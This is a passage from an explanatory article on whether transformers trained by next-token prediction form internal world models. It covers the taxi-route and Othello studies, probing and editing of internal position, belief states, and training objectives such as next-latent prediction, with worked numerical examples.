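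The approximation could make behaviour less stable, because a variable that retains traces of its token might work less well with some tokens than with others. The earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests that this may explain content effects, in which a model, like a person, reasons better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. If so, the internal variable should be wrong or unclear on the problems the model gets wrong. If the variable is correct on those problems, the fault lies in a later step.

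## Keeping track of a situation

The rules ABA and ABB stay fixed throughout a short prompt, but in a game or on a journey, a model has to update its representation of the situation after every move. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied this with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. They trained a transformer only on lists of moves, but could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. They also edited this internal representation of the board to test whether the predicted moves depended on it.

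An internal board is a candidate world model, meaning a structure that mirrors an environment's states and the transitions between them, and that the network uses. The longest-running argument about whether next-token prediction produces world models is about models trained on taxi routes.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the origin, destination and moves of one ride, such as "N NW E", followed by an end token. A move is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction.

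The researchers made three sets of rides. In the first, each ride took the shortest path between the pick-up and drop-off points of a real taxi journey. In the second, they added random delays to the streets before finding the shortest path. In the third, every turn was random. They trained a separate transformer on each set.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Almost every top prediction was legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

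Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the models' routes. A program followed each route through the real streets and added a street whenever a move matched none. The map from the random-walk model had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, the researchers changed random moves in correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model had an incoherent map rather than a good map and occasional mistakes.

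The models also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with the legal move the model rated lowest, the shortest-path model's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of moves replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 51% of its rides valid even when 75% of moves were replaced.

### Two routes to the same corner

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model because many situations allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and picked a column at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

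They therefore proposed two metrics that compare whole continuations. In the taxi task, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. The compression metric tests whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Suppose one taxi drives east and then north, another drives north and then east, and both arrive at the same corner with the same destination. The researchers sample a continuation after the first route and look up its probabilities after the second:

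| Route so far | North | East | End of ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, north | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| North, east | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.57 |

The model accepts a token if its probability is above 0.01. In this made-up example, it accepts "east" after one route and rejects it after the other, although both taxis are at the same corner. The real test samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a pair fails if any token in them falls below the threshold. The compression score is the average share of pairs that pass.

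The distinction metric uses routes that lead to different states. Suppose a taxi can drive north twice from one corner but only once from another. "North" is legal from both, so it takes the continuation "north, north" to tell them apart. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let $D$ be the set of all such continuations, whatever their length. Let $\hat{B}$ and $\hat{D}$ be the corresponding sets according to the model. Then

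$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{D}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap D|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
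| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed to treat matching states alike about half the time. This is a serious failure, because the compression test directly measures state consistency. The other two models' low scores are harder to judge, because training only on direct routes does little to teach a model to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability of 1%.

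### The map inside the random-walk model

Apart from the probe, all these tests examine a model's output or its predicted probabilities. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal vectors of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they computed a difference-of-means direction, which is the difference between the model's average vector there and its overall average. On new rides, these directions identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

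Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by editing its internal position. Suppose the destination is one block north of corner X and one block east of corner T. A taxi at X must go north to complete the ride. When the taxi reaches X, the researchers subtract the direction for X from the model's vector and add the direction for T. If the model uses its internal position, it should now choose east.

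In 200 such cases, the edit produced the predicted move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when it used the directions of random intersections and 0% without an edit. The researchers had used these same cases to choose the strength of the edit, 1.5 times the natural size of the directions. But the effect also held in the full set of 24,877 cases, where the average probability of the predicted move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

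A street map must also record which moves are legal at each intersection and where they lead. Beckmann and colleagues applied the model's own output step to the average vector for each intersection, which gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the model also records where streets lead, they added an intersection's direction to an otherwise averaged ride, supplied a move and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

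Linear probes also predicted the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time when the starting intersection was not in the probes' training data. Latitude and longitude can also be read from the model, but the researchers did not show that the model uses them.

### A running position and a compass

The model tracks its position mainly by updating earlier estimates of it, rather than by retracing every move from the start. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, Beckmann and colleagues could decode the current intersection with 99.8% accuracy. This fell to 14.8% when they erased the position information stored at earlier tokens, but only to 99.0% when they subtracted the directions for the earlier moves. Accuracy was 60.0% when they kept only the most recent earlier position and 91.7% when they kept the last six, so the model combines several recent estimates instead of relying on the latest one alone.

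Position and legal moves are still not enough to reach a destination. For this the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a flat plane within its vectors where the angle corresponds to the direction of the destination. They found the plane by averaging the vectors for each of 16 compass directions and combining the averages into two axes, $v_{\cos}$ and $v_{\sin}$. The direction encoded in a centred vector $h$ is

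$$\theta = \text{atan2}(h \cdot v_{\sin},\; h \cdot v_{\cos})$$

where atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. If the two products are equal and positive, for example, the angle is 45 degrees. The median error on new rides was 18.1 degrees.

When the researchers set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Staying on the streets and reaching the destination therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms, and counting legal moves measures only the first.

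### How a faithful map produces illegal moves

The model stores its intersections in superposition, with 244 dimensions accounting for 90% of the variation among 4,516 directions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees, so a strong signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

In two dimensions, let the direction for the true intersection be (1, 0) and the direction for a wrong one be (0.6, 0.8). If the position signal has a strength of 10 and other activity adds (0, 4), the model's vector is (10, 4). The true intersection scores 10 and the wrong one scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2, so the model favours moves that are legal at the true one. If the signal weakens to 3 while the map (the two directions) and the other activity stay the same, the vector is (3, 4). The true intersection then scores 3 and the wrong one scores 5, so the model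 favours moves that are legal at the wrong one.

Beckmann and colleagues found this pattern in their "stress test", where the model generates rides between pairs of intersections sampled in the same way as those used for the strange map. The model reached the destination on 81% of pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves in the stress test, compared with 9 in training, because the training rides were random walks, which tend to stay near their starting point.

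The position signal weakens as the destination gets further away, and noise grows with the number of moves taken. Both effects apply when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, and the signal drops sharply. These states made up 0.1% of states in rides like the training data and 5.4% of states in the stress test, but 57.4% of the illegal moves in the stress test happened in them.

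The detour test puts the taxi in similar situations. At each move, it has a 75% chance of forcing the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, as long as the destination stays reachable. The model made an illegal move on 25.6% of these rides. A single forced move did not weaken the position signal much, but many forced moves together kept the taxi far from its destination on a very unusual route.

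Not every illegal move in the stress test came from mistaking one intersection for another:

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a similar direction is most active |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but others still promote illegal moves |
| Full corruption | 29% | The most active intersection has little in common with the true one |
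| Giving up | 16% | A signal to stop is active and the position is noisy |

Most of the rest occurred because the program happened to pick a move that the model had given a very low probability. Removing noise from the position signal cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90% in all four groups.

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position by adding the true intersection's direction after every move:

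| Test | Original model | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

Reinforcement removed about two-thirds of the failures in the stress test, but only about a quarter in the detour test and a third in the compression test. A weak position signal is therefore an important cause of the failures, though this experiment leaves many of them unexplained. Reinforcement is only a diagnostic tool, because the researchers had to know the true position to apply it.

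The reanalysis also changes what a low compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could decode the same, correct intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, during the continuation. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

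Part of this fall could come from the test's strictness. The typical continuation was 17 moves long for the nearest destinations and 85 for the furthest, so 30 continuations contain about 510 and 2,550 tokens respectively. If one token in a thousand failed at random, about 60% of pairs would pass with the short continuations and 8% with the long ones. The real model also made illegal moves more often when the destination was far away.

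The model losing track of its position may also explain why its errors produced a stranger map than random errors did. After a random change to one move, the rest of the route still fits the real streets. If the model loses track of its position, it may continue as if it were at another intersection, so the program has to add a street that leads somewhere implausible.

### Harmless errors and recovery

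Many position errors do no immediate harm because the model tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves in similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the model's direction for that intersection was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. They call this affordance packing, after "affordance", the psychological term for an action that a situation allows.

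Suppose a taxi is at an intersection where it can go north, south or east. If the model confuses this intersection with another that allows the same three moves, its next move will still be legal, but if it confuses it with one that allows only west, the next move will be illegal. Interference usually activates intersections that the model represents with similar directions, and these tend to share the same legal moves. In the harmless errors studied, the true and mistaken intersections typically had identical legal moves, whereas in errors that led to an illegal move, the overlap was only about a third.

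This arrangement only keeps the next move legal. To recover its place, the model uses the positions stored at earlier tokens, since most of those positions are still correct. Beckmann and colleagues tested this on 400 errors that the model corrected at the next move. When the model could use only the last three positions, it found the right intersection in 43.5% of these cases, compared with 74% of similar cases without a preceding error. The model therefore relies on a longer record of positions when recovering from an error than in ordinary driving. Across the stress test, the model recovered from 67.8% of position errors within five moves.

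### Random walks and shortest paths

The reanalysis recovered the map of only one of the three original models. The table compares all three with a smaller random-walk model, which has as many layers as the large one but uses vectors of 384 numbers instead of 1,600.

| Model | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersection found by probe | Legal stress-test rides | Successful detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
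| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The noisy-shortest-path model and the large random-walk model have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training. The noisy-shortest-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens and the random-walk model about 4.7 billion, so the quantity of text does not explain it. The random-walk model did see more distinct rides, 91 million compared with 31 million. Random walks also reach the same corner by many routes and include turns that a sensible driver would avoid, so they reveal more of the map.

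The figures for shortest paths depend partly on how they were measured. In a separate experiment on that model, an ordinary probe identified the current intersection with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for difference-of-means directions. But position edits based on the probe worked in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for edits based on difference-of-means directions. Much of the information is therefore present in the model, but neither method reliably controlled its moves.

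The small random-walk model lost its place on 0.56% of moves in the stress test, compared with 1.52% for the large model, although their internal maps were about equally good. When the small model lost its place, it recovered within five moves 91.2% of the time. A third random-walk model, trained by next-latent prediction, lost its place even less often. Models with similar maps can therefore differ in how reliably they use them. The small model's advantage over the large one may not come from its size, because it processed about six times as many training tokens.

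Beckmann and colleagues also followed a small random-walk model through training. After 1,500 steps, it encoded the exact set of legal moves at 87% of intersections, but its position was reliably decodable at only 9%. At that stage, 3% of its stress-test rides were legal throughout. After 45,000 steps, position was reliably decodable at 98% of intersections and 87% of rides were legal throughout. Behaviour improved along with the representation of position, long after the model had learned which moves were legal at most intersections. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because many other things change during training.

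### Using a representation in a new task

An accurate map could still be tied to the task that produced it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an "inductive-bias probe", which measures how a model generalises when it learns a new task from very few examples, without examining the model's vectors as an ordinary probe does.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two lists of moves leading to the same board had the same label. They trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, recorded its predictions on other lists and repeated the process with 100 different sets of labels. If the model generalises from the board, it should give the same prediction for two lists that lead to the same board. Let $\hat{m}(x)$ be its prediction for a list of moves $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the resulting board.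 The two measures are

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ measures whether the model gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and $D$ measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Both are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that always gave the same answer would score well on $R$ and badly on $D$.

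An Othello transformer whose top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time scored 0.703 on $R$ and 0.624 on $D$. The same network without training on the game scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the transformer better at generalising by board. In four other architectures, this training raised $R$ but lowered $D$.

The transformer did better on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to identify which player had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had not learned the game. So it had learned something useful about the board, even though its predictions after training on 100 random labels did not follow the board closely.

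Vafa and colleagues also found that the models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they had different ones. They think this suggests that the models generalise from legal moves instead of from the full board. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in a taxi model that also represented individual intersections precisely, so grouping alone is not evidence that a detailed map is missing. But grouping could hurt a model on a new task where two boards with the same legal moves need different answers.

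In their most striking example, a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly, and the researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on them. They searched for a formula that matched its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. In one sample, the best match made the force depend only on the mass of one body, through a cosine of a cosine. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

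Language models can also build a map from a single prompt and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid and gave models a random walk as a list of words. If "lamp" is next to "river" on the grid, the two words often appear one after the other. As the walk gets longer, the model's vectors for neighbouring words move closer together. One measure of this is

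$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For three words in a line with the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1 and 2, counting each pair once, $E$ is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. If the vectors were 0, 2 and 1, it would be (4 + 1) / 6 = 0.83, so a low value means that the vectors reflect the layout.

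Lepori and colleagues then gave the models examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The four open-weight models they tested got at most about 40% right on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The layout was also less clear in the vectors for the words in the examples than in those for the same words in the walk, so the models had not fully carried it over from the walk to the examples, where the task required it.

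In a simpler test, the models only had to give a possible next word in the walk. They did this well when they could continue the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply. The layout was about equally clear in their vectors in both cases.

Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a readable map can be "inert", Lepori and colleagues' term for a map that plays no causal role in the response. The taxi model's map does play a causal role, because editing its position changes the model's next move.

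### What remains of the criticism

The claim that the random-walk model lacks a coherent street map no longer looks tenable. The practical warning from Vafa and colleagues still stands, because an accurate map inside the model does not help a passenger who is directed down a street that does not exist. The model does not reliably give the same continuations to two routes that end at the same corner, even if it represents the corner correctly both times.

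The concern about training data has become stronger. The random-walk model is the most favourable case, but few people drive at random. The models trained on purposeful routes had much weaker maps, although one of them found shortest paths almost perfectly. The same contrast appears in Othello, where a transformer trained on artificial games scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When 1% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, 99% of the first model's games remained valid, but only 66% of the second's. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain few examples of what happens after a bad one.

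In their reanalysis, Beckmann and colleagues showed that the taxi model uses its map to drive, but they did not test whether it could use the map for new tasks, such as estimating the distance between two corners.

It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to general language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed where each of three people sat, but scored only 0.21 for compression when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. It might have represented those arrangements badly, or represented them well and failed to use them. The taxi model shows that answers alone are not enough to tell which happened, and the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal activity.

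## Training a model to predict its own next internal state

The taxi models learned their maps only because a map helped them predict the next turn. Their training did not directly reward an internal representation of the correct intersection. Researchers have since added training objectives that encourage a model to keep a usable summary of its situation at every step. Whether these objectives are worth adding depends partly on what next-token training already achieves by itself.

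### Do small errors add up?

A model with perfect next-token probabilities would also generate whole documents with the right frequencies. Real models are imperfect, and a common argument holds that even small imperfections ruin long outputs. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and the chance of 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

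The arithmetic is right, but it only gives the chance of a run with no errors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 50% chance of getting back on. In the long run it will be off track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, of the time, so it has about a 98% chance of being on track at step 100, even though the chance of an error-free run is still 37%. Which figure matters depends on the task. The large taxi model recovered from about two-thirds of its position errors within five moves, but it could not take back an illegal move.

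Errors can also make further errors more likely. During training, a model reads correct text up to the token it has to predict, a procedure called "teacher forcing". When it generates text, it reads its own output, including any mistakes, and may face situations its training never covered. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias".

### A shortcut learned from correct text

Teacher forcing can also prevent the model from ever learning the skill it needs. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with a puzzle called the path-star graph, in which several separate arms extend from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of links, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the central node to the goal.

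Suppose node 7 is at the centre and the arms are 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–10. If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. With teacher forcing, the model faces these predictions:

| Correct path so far | Possible next nodes in the list of links | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2, 5 or 3 | 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | 8 |

Only the first choice requires planning. The model could make it by working backwards from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5. For each later node, it can look up the previous node in the list and copy the one that follows. Once it has learned to do this, the later nodes produce almost no training error, so they no longer train it to plan. The only remaining training signal comes from the first node, which requires a chain of lookups that is of little use until every step works.

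A model that relies on the trick guesses the first node and then follows that arm perfectly, so here it reaches the goal a third of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. This failure differs from compounding error because the model makes one bad choice and its later steps are all consistent with that choice.

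### A guarantee for longer passages

A model that planned would also predict the first node correctly, so the shortcut is not the best solution to the training objective. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that when training does find the best solution available to a network of a given size, minimising next-token loss can make the model's longer passages hard to tell from real text.

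The proof uses a distinguisher, a program that reads some real text followed by $k$ more tokens and outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 if a sum is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 when the model wrote the $k$ tokens and when they are real. By the theorem, training can produce a model against which no distinguisher up to a chosen size has an advantage greater than a chosen $\epsilon$.

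Suppose a distinguisher flags 20% of the model's continuations and 10% of real ones, so its advantage $\alpha$ is 0.1. If we multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the flagged share falls to 18.4%. Cao and Vempala show that a correction of this kind can always reduce the average next-token loss by at least

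$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

which is 0.00025 for a window of ten tokens. They also show that a slightly larger network can include the correction. If making the network larger no longer reduces the loss by that much, no distinguisher with that advantage can exist. The loss can only fall by this amount a limited number of times, so trying two neighbouring sizes from a large enough range is usually sufficient.

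The required network size does not depend on the length of the document. However, the proof covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and assumes that training finds the minimum loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, may not find it. On the path-star graph, for example, it learns a shortcut instead. The bound on the network's running time also grows exponentially with the window. Running time matters for a prompt such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A document generator could choose two primes and multiply them before writing anything, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it. Cao and Vempala show that if factoring is as hard as most researchers believe, efficient next-token models must fail at this once the numbers are large enough.

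The most important condition for stability is that the distinguisher always starts from real text. The theorem therefore covers what a model writes after a correct passage, but does not guarantee that the model will recover from its own mistake.

### Belief states

A model could keep track of a situation by storing, at every token, everything from the past that matters for the future. Such a summary is called a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it as a function $b_t$ of the tokens so far such that

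$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the future. Here $X_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $X_{t+1:T}$ is the rest. In other words, the summary is as useful as the full history for answering any question about what comes next. For a taxi ride, the current intersection and the destination are enough.

A transformer can predict the next token well without having a belief state at every position. For example, if two recipes begin "Vegan soup. Take a large" and "Beef soup. Take a large", the next word is probably "pot" in both, so the vector at "large" can omit the kind of soup. When the recipe gets to the ingredients, the model can use attention to retrieve this information from "Vegan" or "Beef". A recurrent network would have to carry it forward.

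Transformers can nevertheless form belief states without special training. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from small machines with hidden states. Suppose such a machine has two equally likely states and emits "a" 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. After one "a", an ideal observer assigns 80% probability to the machine having been in the first state. With three hidden states, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs can form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recovered these patterns from the residual stream with a linear map. They also found that the residual stream contained information distinguishing beliefs with identical next-token probabilities.

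Ordinary training can therefore produce summaries with more information than predicting the next token requires, at least for small artificial processes. But a linear map shows only that the information is readable, and the result doesn't guarantee that a model will form a belief state for a long text.

### How next-latent prediction works

Teoh and colleagues add an objective that encourages belief states. In their method, next-latent prediction or NextLat, "latent" means the model's own internal vector rather than an entry in a sparse autoencoder. The transformer reads the text as usual and produces a final-layer vector $h_t$ at each position. A small extra network then receives $h_t$ and the token that actually comes next, and tries to predict the transformer's next vector:

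$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = h_t + f_\psi(h_t, X_{t+1})$$

The extra network, which I'll call the predictor, cannot look back at earlier tokens. It can also feed its prediction into itself, along with the next correct token, to predict vectors up to $d$ steps ahead. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \frac{\lambda_h}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}[h_{t+i}], \hat{h}_{t+i}\big) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+i}) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{h}_{t+i})\big)$$

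averaged over positions. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$ is the usual next-token loss. The SmoothL1 term compares the predicted and actual vectors, using half the squared difference when it is small and roughly the absolute difference when it is large. If the actual vector is (1.4, 3.2) and the prediction is (1.5, 3.0), the differences are 0.1 and −0.2, and the average loss is (0.005 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.0125. The last term compares the next-token probabilities that the two vectors lead to.

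"sg" stands for stop-gradient, which prevents this term from changing the target vector to make it easier to predict. Without it, training might reduce the loss by making all the vectors alike. The term still affects the transformer by changing the earlier vector $h_t$.

In the soup example, suppose the text continues "pot and add the", followed by "lentils" or "bones" depending on the recipe. The vector at "the" has to record the kind of soup so that the model can predict the ingredient. The predictor must produce that vector from the vector at "add" and the token "the". The token is the same in both recipes, so the vector at "add" has to record the kind of soup too. The same reasoning applies to the vectors at "and", "pot" and "large".

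Teoh and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. If the model's next-token probabilities are exactly right and the predictor perfectly matches the transformer's next vector, then every $h_t$ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. The second-to-last vector is sufficient because it predicts the last token. If a vector is sufficient for the rest of the text, the one before it is too, because it predicts the next token and, together with that token, determines the vector that follows. The theorem only requires predicting one step ahead, although predicting more steps provides more training signal.

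The theorem does not prove that the belief state is short, as the word "compact" in the paper's title might suggest, because a complete copy of the history also satisfies the definition. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would give the same continuations to two histories in the same situation even without the predictor. The claim that NextLat makes imperfect models more stable therefore depends on experiments.

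After training, developers can discard the predictor, because the transformer never uses it to compute $h_t$. In models with about 1.3 billion parameters, adding the predictor barely changed training speed for $d = 1$. (They can also keep it to draft several tokens for the transformer to check. This made generation up to 3.3 times faster.)

### Predicting several tokens instead

Multi-token prediction is a simpler way to make a model look ahead. Extra layers use the vector at "large" to predict "pot" and several tokens after it. Training then favours recording the kind of soup in that vector only if the ingredient is within the prediction window. In a variant called joint multi-token prediction, the model also receives the correct tokens between "large" and the one being predicted. Teoh and colleagues prove that this variant can learn belief states, but only if its window is long enough to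 reveal every difference that will matter later.

The Belief State Transformer, by Edward Hu and colleagues, learns belief states by using a second transformer that reads text backwards. It trains on many pairs of a text's beginning and a later ending, predicting the token just after the beginning and the token just before the ending. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, its training was more than three times slower than NextLat's, even with only 10% of these pairs.

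Training a model to predict tokens further ahead can also teach it false transitions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with a linear model trained on two journeys, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model also predicts two steps ahead, its score for E after A is the sum of contributions through C and D. If C scores 0.8, D scores 0 and each counts fully towards E, then E scores 0.8, and raising either C or D by 0.1 raises E to 0.9. Training therefore strengthened the step from A to D, which was absent from the data. Zhong and colleagues call such steps structural hallucinations.

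Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement, adds two loss terms to multi-token prediction. One pulls each predicted vector towards the vector the model later produces, and the other pulls it towards the embedding of the correct token. Like NextLat, the method discards its extra layers after training.

Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the internal vectors were for journeys with the same goal, both when the next position was the same and when it differed. Both kinds of look-ahead training in the table used four tokens.

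| Graph and next position | Next token | Multi-token | With enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, same | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Random graph, different | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Street-like graph, same | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Street-like graph, different | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

State consistency depends on how much more similar the vectors are when the next position is the same than when it differs. This gap grew from 0.13 to 0.23 on the street-like graph but shrank from 0.18 to 0.12 on the random graph, so much of the extra similarity on the random graph came from vectors becoming more alike in general.

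### Results on puzzles

On path-star graphs, NextLat solved close to 100% of puzzles in all three layouts tested, the largest of which had seven arms. Teoh and colleagues trained every method on a fixed set of 200,000 puzzles, using five random seeds. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller layouts but began to fail on the largest. It had done better in earlier work, which used fewer node labels and generated new puzzles throughout training.

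NextLat probably succeeds because its predictor isn't given the list of links, so it can't use the lookup trick. The vector at the central node therefore has to contain information about what lies further along the arm. The researchers also set the prediction window to reach the goal from the centre, which requires knowing how far ahead the model needs to predict.

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. Given 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, for example, a model can write 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Teoh and colleagues tested models on target numbers that were absent from training. Next-token training solved 33.1% of puzzles and the Belief State Transformer solved 42.3%. The other results depended on how many extra steps ahead the training looked:

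| Training | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

NextLat has a large advantage with one step and a small one with eight. The results are averages over three seeds with no measure of spread, so it is hard to know whether the 1.4-point gap at eight steps is real. With one step, NextLat still solved 50.7% of puzzles when the researchers kept only the term that compares vectors, but 38.2% when they kept only the term that compares probabilities. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting the internal state.

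Most false equations appeared in the last line of a solution. If poor choices in earlier lines had left a model unable to make the target, it would write a false equation with the target as its result. With one-step training, the last equation was valid in 54.8% of NextLat's solutions, compared with 42.3% for the next best method. This improvement probably reflects better planning, since none of the models could revise an earlier line.

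A third puzzle tests how long a model can keep track of a changing state. The model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and reports the current order after each one. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on series of 12 rearrangements and tested them on series of 36. NextLat improved the transformer's results within 12 steps, but neither the NextLat transformer nor the ordinary one could handle the longer series. The predictor, however, was more than 95% accurate at 36 steps when it started from the transformer's vector for the first token and then ran on its own.

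The predictor succeeds because it applies the same update at every step, whereas a shallow transformer has to compute the result of the whole series with a fixed number of layers. Discarding the predictor therefore keeps generation simple but removes the component that tracked the state best.

### Results on ordinary text

Gains on ordinary text were much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Average accuracy on eight language benchmarks was 58.82% with next-token training, 58.79% with NextLat predicting one step ahead, and 59.21% with NextLat predicting two steps ahead.

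They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual text. NextLat with two steps was slightly worse on the web pages (10.88 compared with 10.52) and on Wikipedia text (18.44 compared with 17.93). It was better on LAMBADA (17.83 compared with 20.26), a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. These figures don't include results from repeated training runs, and the benchmarks don't measure any of the four kinds of stability directly.

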